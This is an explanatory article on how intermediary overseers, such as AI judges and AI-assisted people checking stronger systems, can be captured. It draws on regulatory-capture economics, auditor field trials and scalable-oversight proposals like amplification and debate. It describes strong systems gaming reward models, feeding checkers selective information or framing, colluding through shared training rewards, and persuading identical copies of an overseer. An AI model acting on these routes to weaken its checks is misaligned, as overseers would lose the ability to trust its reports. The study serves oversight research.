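# Capture of intermediary overseers in chains from weak supervisors to strong AI systems

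## What is a chain of overseers, and when is an overseer in it captured?

People who rely on an advanced AI system often cannot check its work themselves. One remedy is to have a weaker model, a panel of models, or a person with an AI assistant examine the system's output and report to them. This creates a chain of overseers. The chain protects people only while the overseer in the middle judges on their behalf, and that overseer can come to judge on the system's behalf instead. Scholars of government call the same problem in a regulator "capture".

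In one short chain, a strong model writes a 500-page technical analysis of a proposed chemical plant and concludes that the plant is safe to open. A weaker model checks the analysis and writes one page about it. An official uses that page to decide whether the plant should open. The official is the *principal*, the party at the weak end of the chain, for whom the oversight exists. The model that wrote the analysis is the *strong system*, which is more capable than the official at this task. The weaker model between them is the *intermediary*.

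Researchers have no settled name for the capture of such an intermediary, and the topic has no literature of its own. The relevant material comes from proposals for overseeing powerful AI, experiments on AI judges and on people with AI assistants, and studies of regulators and auditors who gradually came to side with the firms they inspected. Most of the experiments test a single link, such as one judge assessing one model, and very few test a whole chain.

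### Why the official cannot just read it

Hiring more readers would help the official with the length of the 500 pages, but not with the other difficulties described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The subject may be extremely technical, such as machine code, or as complex as a folded protein, and some consequences arrive late, such as the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. It is sometimes possible to wait for the outcome, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that learning is very slow when feedback takes years. Waiting can also be dangerous, since the outcome at a chemical plant may be an explosion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that produces a million lines of very complicated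 code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

*Scalable oversight* is the field that works on this problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the problem in terms of a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator, which allows the overseer to be a model.

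Much of the field assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Peer reviewers, for example, routinely assess research that would have taken them far more work to carry out. In the plant example, this assumption covers the checker's reading of the analysis but not the official's reading of the page, because the official has almost no way to tell from a single page whether the checker read well.

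### Where the intermediary sits

The plant example is a *relay chain*, in which everyone works on the same case at the same time and each overseer reports on the one above. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who already build such chains. Their supervisory agents sit between human operators and worker agents, flag anomalies and can halt the work.

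A *succession chain* forms over time, as each overseer trains or approves a stronger system that then oversees the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which becomes the trusted model in the next step. Capture is harder to undo here than in a relay chain, where an official who finds the checker captured can replace it and have another checker reread the old analyses. In a succession chain, the captured overseer's verdicts have already shaped its successor, so replacing the overseer after it has retired does not correct the successor.

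The main proposals for scalable oversight give the intermediary different roles. *Amplification* makes an overseer more capable by letting it split a question among many assistants and combine their answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person is asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person reads small parts of it at most and passes narrower questions to copies of a model, which act as the intermediary.

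*Recursive reward modelling*, proposed by Leike and colleagues, combines both kinds of chain. A reward model learns from human feedback what people want, then scores an agent during training. For the first agent, people give this feedback unaided. That agent then helps them evaluate the outputs of a second, more capable agent, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. If the agent being evaluated writes fantasy novels, for example, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, each of which is easier than writing the book. The chain is a relay within each round and a succession across rounds. People's share of the work shrinks over successive rounds. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes grow from round to round or whether the process can be set up to dampen them.

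In *debate*, two strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the judge is human, there is no intermediary between the human and the debaters. But Irving and colleagues expect human time to run short, so they suggest training models to predict the human verdict and decide most debates, which would make those models intermediaries.

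*Weak-to-strong training* means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weaker model stands in for a human supervisor. In a variant called *bootstrapping*, a small model labels data for a medium one, and the medium one, the intermediary, labels data for a large one.

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades, approves or flags another model's output. It corresponds to the checker in the plant example, and much of the evidence about single links comes from experiments on such judges.

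*AI-assisted people* are also intermediaries when they report to someone else. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered hard questions by chatting with an unreliable model. They were also overseeing that model, so much of what they knew came from it.

### Four checkers, one of them captured

*Capture* is a lasting shift in an intermediary's judgments toward what the party it oversees favours, where the evidence does not warrant the shift and the principal does not want it. What a strong system "favours" can be whatever its training has rewarded, which will often be approval of its output, even if the system has nothing like a wish.

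The definition is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose the plant analysis makes 100 disputable claims and 10 of them are wrong.

One checker errs at random. It misses three of the ten wrong claims, a different sort each time, and occasionally objects to a sound one. It is unreliable, but its mistakes do not favour the strong system. Errors can also be systematic without favouring anybody, as when a judge's answers depend on the order of the questions. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested four small language models as judges of regulatory compliance on 49 annotated cases. The best agreed with the annotations 69.1% of the time and another only 51.5%, and changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

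Another checker defers to the strong system on claims of a kind where its own opinion would be correct 70 times in 100 and the strong system is correct 90 times. The checker knows this from long experience, so it accepts all 100 claims. The official learns little from the checker's page, which repeats the analysis in fewer words, but this is not capture, because the evidence justifies deferring.

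A checker may also be fooled once without any lasting effect. For example, it might accept a clever but mistaken derivation in March and catch the same trick in April.

The captured checker finds four of the ten wrong claims and explains them well. The other six are unsupported assumptions about how often safety valves fail, and it lets assumptions like these pass in this analysis and later ones. It used to flag them, and it still does in reports that human engineers write.

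That last detail separates capture from a plain blind spot. Two models that learned from similar data may overlook the same things, a pattern known as *correlated errors*, and Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisory models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor. A checker that has never noticed valve assumptions in anyone's work has not shifted. It becomes captured if the strong system's output comes to rely on that blind spot, so that the checker's verdicts on that output become less accurate even though the checker hasn't changed. An Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce shows this drift in a very small chain. As an agent trained against a frozen reward model, the model's score for it rose while its real game score plummeted.

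### Why deference and capture look alike

The official who compares pages will probably trust the wrong checker, because the captured one raises four good objections and looks independent, while the deferential one raises none. The captured checker is also more accurate in this example, with 94 correct verdicts against 90. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of capture.

The captured checker is dangerous because its errors are all in one area. Leike and colleagues observe that if an evaluation leaves out one aspect of a task, the next agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the captured checker's verdicts help to train the strong system, the errors it catches would probably become rarer and the valve assumptions more common.

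To tell deference from capture, the official would have to know whether the valve assumptions are sound, but the official needed a checker because they lacked that kind of knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory with an experimental design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used. It relies on tasks where a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants work without the experts, who grade the result at the end. (In Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment, questions with known answers replaced the experts.) When a model is stronger than every expert, the official has nobody who can grade the result, and can at best plant test cases with known answers among the real ones.

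Good results can hide the difference even in the laboratory. People who chatted with the model in that experiment scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual exam questions, assisted participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that some of the gain may come from people answering when they know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says. People may also talk longer over harder questions, so the correlation does not prove that the questioning was useless. It does show that a team can score well with very little oversight. In a further study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident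 in them, including the wrong ones.

Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, so a decision that favours an industry does not show which cause was at work.

### Incentive, information, framing

Capture can come about in at least three ways, and the plant checker could suffer any of them.

*Capture by incentive* occurs when the intermediary gains from giving a favourable report. Suppose the checker's developer trains it on officials' ratings, and officials rate pages higher when the pages let them approve a plant the same afternoon. Training then makes lenient pages more likely. This can happen even if the checker has no notion of profit, unlike a human inspector who hopes for a job in the industry.

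In *capture by information*, the overseen party supplies or selects what the intermediary sees. The checker cannot hold 500 pages at once, so it follows the strong system's index, which points to the successful valve tests but not the abandoned ones. The checker's judgments may all be fair to the pages it read. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports another version, described by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in which interest groups flood agencies with complex material that the agencies are legally required to consider.

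In *capture by framing*, the intermediary adopts the overseen party's account of what matters and which standard applies. Full access to the facts does not prevent this. For example, the analysis might define a safe plant as one that passes every simulated emergency. The checker then correctly verifies that the plant passes them all, but never asks about emergencies that nobody simulated. The economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, described financial regulators who absorbed the banks' outlook "as if by osmosis".

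These kinds of capture easily occur together. A checker that reads only what is in the index will tend to adopt the standard of importance used to compile it, and a checker that earns good ratings for quick approvals has little to gain by looking elsewhere. The kinds still need different fixes. Giving the checker its own access to the test records would help against a selective index, but it would not correct a standard the checker had already adopted.

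### Capture without a villain

An intermediary can be captured without any bad intent. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but are captured because they depend on the regulated firms for information and cannot review it sceptically, or because they come to see the world as the firms do. The strong system also need not scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of its own. The Atari agent had no plan to corrupt its reward model; training strengthened whatever behaviour scored well. *Collusion*, in which the intermediary and the overseen party coordinate against the principal, is one of several routes to capture.

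The definition here differs from a leading one in the study of regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, and they require that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They have good reason to require this, because an industry can also benefit from a rule by coincidence, by mistake, or because the rule serves the public as well. Observers who look only at who benefits will therefore find capture where there is none. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, since they think false alarms are far more common.

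Requiring intent would exclude too much in AI chains, including everything that ordinary training can do to a checker. Dropping the requirement removes a safeguard, so the definition's wording about evidence has to replace it. A series of favourable pages about chemical plants does not prove that the checker is captured. Anyone claiming capture has to show that the valve assumptions were unsound, that the checker could have found this out or once did, and that its leniency toward the strong system's work persists from one analysis to the next.

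## How do human inspectors, auditors and regulators get captured?

Economists first explained regulatory capture by looking at who gains from regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule adds one dollar to the ticket price for ten million passengers, and five airlines split the money equally. No passenger will hire a lawyer over one dollar, but each airline gains two million dollars and will spend a good deal to keep it. Engstrom (2013) describes capture in this classic account as a structural problem, because the same interests keep winning when the stakes are uneven and some groups organise more easily than others.

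Stigler's argument explains why an industry would want a friendly regulator, but not how it gets one when the official has a salary and a duty to the public.

### The engineer who samples the pieces

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) models capture with three parties. A principal owns the enterprise, an agent does the work, and a supervisor's only role is to find out about the work and report on it. The supervisor corresponds to the intermediary overseer, and the agent to the strong AI system. Tirole's examples include a government, its defence department and a contractor, as well as a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

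In his main example, a worker in a workshop makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner has to pay on delivery, before learning how good they are. The owner hires a production engineer to take a sample of fixed size, count the faulty pieces and report the number. The engineer can understate the number, for instance by finding five faulty pieces and showing the owner only two. Overstating it is harder, because the worker would demand to see the extra faulty pieces.

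If the owner can see every payment that anyone makes, honest reports cost him little. He pays the engineer a fixed wage, whatever the report, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. Because the wage carries no risk, a cautious engineer will take the job for no more than other employers offer. The owner then lowers the worker's pay as the reported faults rise, which gives the worker a reason to take care. The owner ends up as well informed as if he had sampled the pieces himself. A fixed wage also gives the engineer no reason to tell the truth, but Tirole notes that a tiny bonus for reporting faults would provide one.

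Now suppose the worker and the engineer can pay each other in secret. They can redivide whatever the owner pays them, so they care only about their combined pay. If the total is highest for a low count of faults, they report a low count whatever the engineer found. If the owner instead pays more in total for a high count, the pair gains from faults and the worker has no reason to avoid them. No payment scheme based on the report gets the worker to make any effort, so the owner may as well pay a flat amount. The engineer's wage, which would buy full information if secret payments were impossible, now buys none, and the owner does better without an engineer.

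This example, which Tirole calls extreme, depends on the owner never observing anything connected with quality. If customers complained later, the owner could tie the engineer's pay to their complaints, and the engineer would have a reason to press the worker. This remedy is weakest where people most need an overseer, such as at a chemical plant whose faults may stay hidden until an explosion.

### What an honest report costs

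A secret favour is usually worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the giver. A holiday that costs the giver 1,000 may be worth 500 to an inspector who would rather have had the cash. Economists who followed Tirole used this loss to calculate the cost of keeping an inspector honest. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* (Chiou, 2017) sets out the calculation for a government that buys from a firm.

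Suppose a government buys from a firm whose cost is either 200 or 300. The government does not know which, so it pays 300 to be sure of delivery, and a low-cost firm keeps the extra 100. A supervisor sometimes finds a document proving that the cost is 200, in which case the government pays only 200. The firm would pay up to 100 to have the supervisor hide the document. If half of any bribe is lost in the transfer, the supervisor can receive at most 50, so the government must pay the supervisor at least 50 to hand it over. In general, the reward must be at least the firm's gain from concealment multiplied by the share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor.

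The government saves 100 on the purchase and spends 50 on the reward, so it gains 50. If only a tenth of the bribe were lost, the reward would have to be 90 and the government would gain 10. If none were lost, the government would gain nothing from having the supervisor. Anything that makes favours harder to pass therefore lowers the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest.

### Hidden evidence and forged evidence

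The supervisor in that example can hide the document but cannot invent one. Economists call such evidence *hard* information. *Soft* information, such as an opinion, is anything the supervisor could assert whether or not it is true. According to *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021), Tirole concluded in 1986 that a corruptible supervisor is still worth having, but becomes less useful as the evidence becomes more difficult to verify, and useless once nobody can verify it.

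Later economists found that forgery matters less in some settings. Baliga (1999), whose result Chiou re-examines, showed that in the buying example the government does equally well whether or not evidence can be forged. A forged proof of low costs would only hurt the firm, so the firm has no reason to pay for one. The government can also check the supervisor against the firm's own report and its decision whether to produce.

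In Chiou's reverse case, the government offers only 200 by default, and the supervisor looks for proof that the firm's cost is 300, which would help the firm. If nobody can forge this proof, the government doesn't have to pay the supervisor to report honestly, because a high-cost firm wants the proof shown and a low-cost firm cannot obtain any. If the supervisor can forge it, a low-cost firm will pay for a false certificate, so the government has to reward the supervisor for admitting that there is no proof. With 100 at stake and half of any bribe lost, the necessary rewards are as follows.

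| What the supervisor looks for | Supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it | Supervisor can also forge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that hurts the firm (low cost) | 50 for handing over the proof | 50, as before |
| Proof that helps the firm (high cost) | 0 | 50 for reporting that there is no proof |

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that even forgeable evidence keeps some value if the supervisor does not know the firm's exact cost. Such a supervisor has to guess what terms to demand in a secret deal with the firm, and the resulting distortions in the deal benefit the principal. A supervisor who knows the cost exactly can strike a perfect bargain, so the two act as a single party and the supervisor's reports become worthless. A supervisor who knows nothing is also useless, so the most valuable one in this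 model knows a good deal about the firm, but not everything.

Allowing some collusion is sometimes better than preventing all of it. Che and colleagues consider a supervisor who watches two workers and sometimes makes mistakes. The contract in their model gives both workers a reason to work, so a finding that both were idle must be a mistake, and punishing them for it would discourage effort. Letting the supervisor and workers agree to suppress that finding corrects the mistake. This arrangement is better only when the supervisor is moderately accurate. If the supervisor is very accurate, the principal should prevent all collusion.

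### Favours, jobs and long acquaintance

Outside formal models, overseers are rarely captured with money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. In return, a foreman got a calmer workshop and workers who blamed their troubles on somebody higher up. The favour can also be a job, as when defence contractors hire the officials they used to deal with. A principal who notices such a hire can do little about it, because the contractor can always say that it hired the official for talent.

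No court enforces bargains of this kind, so the parties rely on dealing with each other again. The agent is also better placed than the principal to judge the overseer's loyalty. A worker knows how carelessly he worked and can tell at once whether the foreman covered for him, while the owner would need a very long record. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations often keep overseers from forming close ties with the people they oversee. France moves its elite civil servants between posts, firms pay outside consultants who know less about the business but owe nobody there any favours, and journals hide the names of referees. Where that isn't possible, organisations fall back on rigid rules. A foreman, for example, may not be allowed to excuse an absence even when he knows the excuse is good.

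An overseer may collude without receiving a favour in return. In a suggestion for further work, Tirole writes that a colonel who reports his regiment's mistakes also admits that he supervised it badly.

The most familiar suspicion is that officials are captured by the prospect of jobs in the industry they regulate, known as the "revolving door". *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why these jobs might work better than bribes. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official can learn that friendliness is rewarded by watching whom the industry has hired before. The evidence is much weaker than the theory. *The revolving door* (Zheng, 2015) reports that a growing number of empirical studies find either no conclusive capture effect or an opposite one. Chiou's model offers a possible reason. A supervisor who wants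 a better job wants to appear good at uncovering information. This ambition makes collusion more expensive when the findings would hurt the firm, but makes false findings more tempting when they would help it.

### Capture without a bribe

Officials can also lose control of a decision without gaining anything from it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic substances. Agencies cannot turn submissions away, and almost nothing requires senders to be brief. Well-funded parties send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions for reconsideration throughout the life of a rule. Citizens' groups with less money can't keep reading the growing record and drop out, so the well-funded parties can win by outlasting them, without persuading anyone. The agency also loses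 its main help in sorting what matters from what doesn't.

Wagner stresses that this happens even to officials determined to resist. It can also happen when the dominant party has no wish to manipulate anyone, because the procedure rewards submitting more material. She calls the problem "filter failure" and traces it to Congress and the courts. She does not object to openness. Her proposed reforms include making participants condense what they submit and setting powerful interests against one another so that each exposes what the others have buried.

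Kwak studies officials who have read the material and been persuaded by it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US bank regulators repeatedly loosened rules in ways the banks wanted. In 2003 one of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed to override more state laws on behalf of national banks. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but it kept the core of the plan. Self-interest may explain some of this, since at least one agency depended on fees from the banks it supervised, but Kwak doubts that it explains everything. Regulators also act on what they think is right, and he asks where those beliefs come from.

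Kwak's answer is *cultural capture*, which the website ProMarket says works through three mechanisms. Regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they regard as members of their own group. They also give more weight to people they see as having higher social, economic or intellectual status, and to people they know socially. The third mechanism fits a remark by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kwak quotes, that people who spend their time with bankers come to think "what's good for Wall Street is good for America". Cultural capture is hard to prove, partly because it doesn't require a regulator to trade a decision for anything. Kwak concedes that the necessary data, such as where regulators' children go to school, are hard to find.

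Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture, so an inspector who shows one need not show the others. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the difficulties that homes had in meeting the standards, and some were simply not tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes, whereas those who hoped for a future job there were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathise with the homes' difficulties.

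These attitudes explained little of how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules, so an inspector who expressed sympathy for nursing homes in a survey was not necessarily lenient. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends far more on the situation than on a person's history or character, and they reject restrictions on hiring from the industry as a remedy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time, which can make an inspectorate more lenient even if no inspector's views change.

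### A trial with pollution auditors

The clearest field evidence on capture by incentive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its High Court has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly emissions audit since 1996, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. To guard against capture, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who file false reports can lose their licence. Plants nevertheless reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the required work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably often inventing readings.

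*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new audit system for two years. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

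The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The repeat readings would also have clustered just under the limit if plants had been tuning their equipment to pass narrowly. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

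The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the repeats.

Some auditing firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The share of readings these firms reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the new system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Comparing the gap between audit and repeat readings within firms gives an estimate in the same direction, but chance could explain it.

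Plants polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most heavily. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

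The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and higher fees, because they were all introduced together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. But the bonuses began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so there was no randomised comparison.

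The Gujarat auditors changed their behavior when their pay changed, which fits Makkai and Braithwaite's view that capture is situational. This counts against an earlier argument by some psychologists and economists that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial, however hard they try. But the Gujarat auditors' behavior may have been easy to change, because an auditor who writes down a false number or skips the reading can simply stop. A regulator who sincerely believes the industry's standard is right would probably change more slowly.

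Observational evidence on credit ratings shows a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### Inspectors who come back

Two studies found that inspectors report fewer violations at sites they have inspected before. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) used inspections of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010, where the state employs the inspectors and the restaurant does not choose them. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported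 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit.

Goodwill is one explanation. Another possible explanation is that returning inspectors recheck what they checked last time and miss things a newcomer would notice, which would be a blind spot rather than capture. Violation counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and neither study has the independent second measurement that made the Gujarat results so informative.

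### Suspicion and proof

Most accusations of capture rest on much less evidence than any of these studies. Carpenter and Moss argue that observers allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They compare such accusations to a murder case in which neighbours heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father days before the father was killed. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it is not enough to convict him.

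In an 1892 letter that scholars have quoted ever since, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. He expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view and serve as "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The letter is evidence of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission did.

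Judging capture by who benefits, a habit Carpenter and Moss trace to Stigler, leads to similar leaps. After large textile firms had complied with US limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that the rule now protected them from new competitors. Inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain their silence. Kwak is similarly cautious about his own case. He argues that the crisis does not prove the earlier decisions were bad, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly and deregulation had plausible arguments behind it at the time. He still thinks it is worth asking why those decisions so regularly favoured the banks.

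### What carries over to AI

Dependence on supplied information carries over most directly to AI systems. Wagner's mechanism works whenever a party produces material faster than the overseer can sort it, as a strong system does when it writes 500 pages about one chemical plant. Chiou's distinction also applies, because a strong system mostly offers evidence in its own favour, and much depends on whether anyone can forge such evidence. Test records that neither the strong system nor the checker can alter are far more useful to an official than either one's statement that the tests went well.

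An AI checker that keeps no memory between cases cannot become familiar with a strong system through repeated dealing, as an inspector can with a restaurant owner. But training can have a similar effect if a developer keeps adjusting the checker on analyses from the same strong system. This complicates any plan to rotate AI checkers as organisations rotate auditors, because another copy of the same model would have the same training.

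A checker's nearest equivalent to a wage is whatever its training rewards. If training rewards only accurate verdicts, the checker is roughly in the position of Tirole's engineer when every payment is visible. Suppose instead that the developer trains the checker and the strong system on a common signal, such as whether the official approves the plant. Both then gain from any report that wins approval, however good or bad the analysis, like the engineer and the worker who share their income. No secret payment is necessary, because the developer has already pooled the rewards. Tirole's logic applies here without Chiou's prices, because training has no equivalent of the half of a bribe that goes missing.

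Careers and social status have no obvious counterpart in a model, but language models learned from text by people who defer to status and favour their own group, so they may have picked up similar tendencies. Only experiments can show whether AI judges are lenient towards other models. AI-assisted people have employers, colleagues and reputations, so everything that captures an inspector can capture them too.

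The departure of the tougher nursing-home inspectors also has a close parallel in how a developer can choose a checker. A developer who tries several and keeps the one that causes the fewest delays will tend to end up with a lenient one, even if no checker changes its standards.

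## Does splitting a question among many assistants protect overseers from persuasion?

A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI checker at once, and amplification assigns such copies separate pieces of one question. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who did most to develop the method, hoped that splitting would make oversight safer as well as faster, since a manipulative argument should do little harm if no single reader sees all of it. His argument is theoretical and has gaps, some of which he pointed out, and experiments have tested very little of it.

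### The loop

In the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, training runs in a loop.

1. A person takes a hard question, such as whether a chemical plant is safe to open, and writes a narrower question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the narrower question. The person reads the answer, asks another question, and after a fixed number of exchanges answers the original one. This is the amplification step, and the person and the copies together form an amplified overseer.
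3. A second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate the person, so that most sessions can run without one.
4. The main model trains on the finished questions and answers until it can give in one step an answer that took the group many. This step is called *distillation*.
5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the loop repeats.

At first the model's answers are close to random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, and by relying on it for them, the person can then answer slightly harder ones. If amplification adds *a* to ability and distillation loses *d*, each round gains *a* − *d*, so the loop makes progress only while *a* is greater than *d*.

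AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It used its current estimates of good moves to guide a slow search through possible games, then trained those estimates on the moves the search selected. But the rules of Go determine who won, while an answer about a chemical plant can be checked only against the overseer's judgment. Christiano and colleagues tested their own loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program in place of the person. The model learned to solve the puzzles without seeing correct answers to them, only somewhat more slowly than one trained on correct answers.

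In the idealised limit of the loop, a person can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it serves as a test case because if even the ideal version would give bad answers, a trained approximation probably would too.

In this scheme, the amplified overseer is the intermediary. The principal is the unaided person, who could not follow what the newest model is doing, and the strong system is the model the group is training. Each group uses copies of the model trained by the previous one, so this is a succession chain. After a few rounds, the person contributes a small part of the overseer's judgment, and earlier models contribute the rest.

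Training itself introduces persuasion into the chain. Human judgment fails badly on some inputs because they are deceptive, threatening or simply strange, and Christiano argues that a system trained hard to win approval will tend to find those inputs. A model that imitates a human overseer will usually fail on them too, so the weakness passes down the chain.

### Chance failures and shared failures

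Christiano separates two problems. *Reliability amplification* combines overseers that sometimes fail by chance into a group that fails less often. *Security amplification* combines overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any single member. An attack here is a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, for instance by persuading it to sabotage the work.

Majority voting protects against independent failures but not against persuasion, so the two need different solutions. Suppose that each of three copies of an assistant fails on one day in a million, independently of the others. Two particular copies fail together on one day in a trillion, and there are three possible pairs, so the majority is wrong on about three days in a trillion. But if a clever argument reaches all three copies and persuades one, it also persuades the others because they are identical,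 so all three vote for the wrong answer.

Even rare arguments of this kind would greatly reduce the benefit of voting. If one arrived on one day in ten million, the majority would fail about 33,000 times as often as it would if the copies failed independently. Christiano's formal statement of reliability amplification therefore assumes that no input defeats every copy. It starts from a random process that nearly always produces an overseer who behaves well on every input, and the goal is a process that does so even more reliably.

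Capture is mostly a security problem in this sense, because copies of a captured intermediary all share its leniency.

### Keeping every piece simple

The argument for security amplification starts from the idea that attacks are complicated. Suppose that researchers could measure the complexity of any question, and that the simplest question able to corrupt a single overseer sets a threshold. Suppose also that the group can keep splitting any question at or above that threshold until every piece falls below it. Then no overseer receives a question that can corrupt it, and an attacker needs a more complex question to corrupt the group than to corrupt one member. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds every attack will be too complex for anyone to find.

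The input has to be split more finely than into chapters. In a procedure called *meta-execution*, no overseer reads the input directly. Suppose an overseer fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. An attacker puts the phrase in a message. One copy of the overseer is told only that there is a sentence made of certain words, and each word is held by another copy that can answer questions about it. The first copy might work out that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something, without ever seeing the phrase. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for the attacker to force any unusual phrase to appear later in the work.

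To judge whether the pieces really are simpler, Christiano imagines asking a thoughtful person to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't malicious. He defines the complexity of a question *Q* as −log μ(*Q*), where μ(*Q*) is the probability that this process picks it. A question picked about once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. He supposes that half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it.

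That last detail lets us calculate an upper limit on a subquestion's complexity. Suppose the original question has a complexity of 40 bits and the overseer splits it into 16 subquestions. Each subquestion is at least 1/32 as probable as any question that leads to it, because there is a 1/2 chance of using this method and a 1/16 chance of choosing that subquestion. If only the original question could have led to it, the calculation guarantees only that its complexity is at most 45 bits, so it might be more complex than the original. If 32 equally likely questions could have led to it, their contributions add up and the limit drops to 40 bits. With 64 such questions, it drops to 39.

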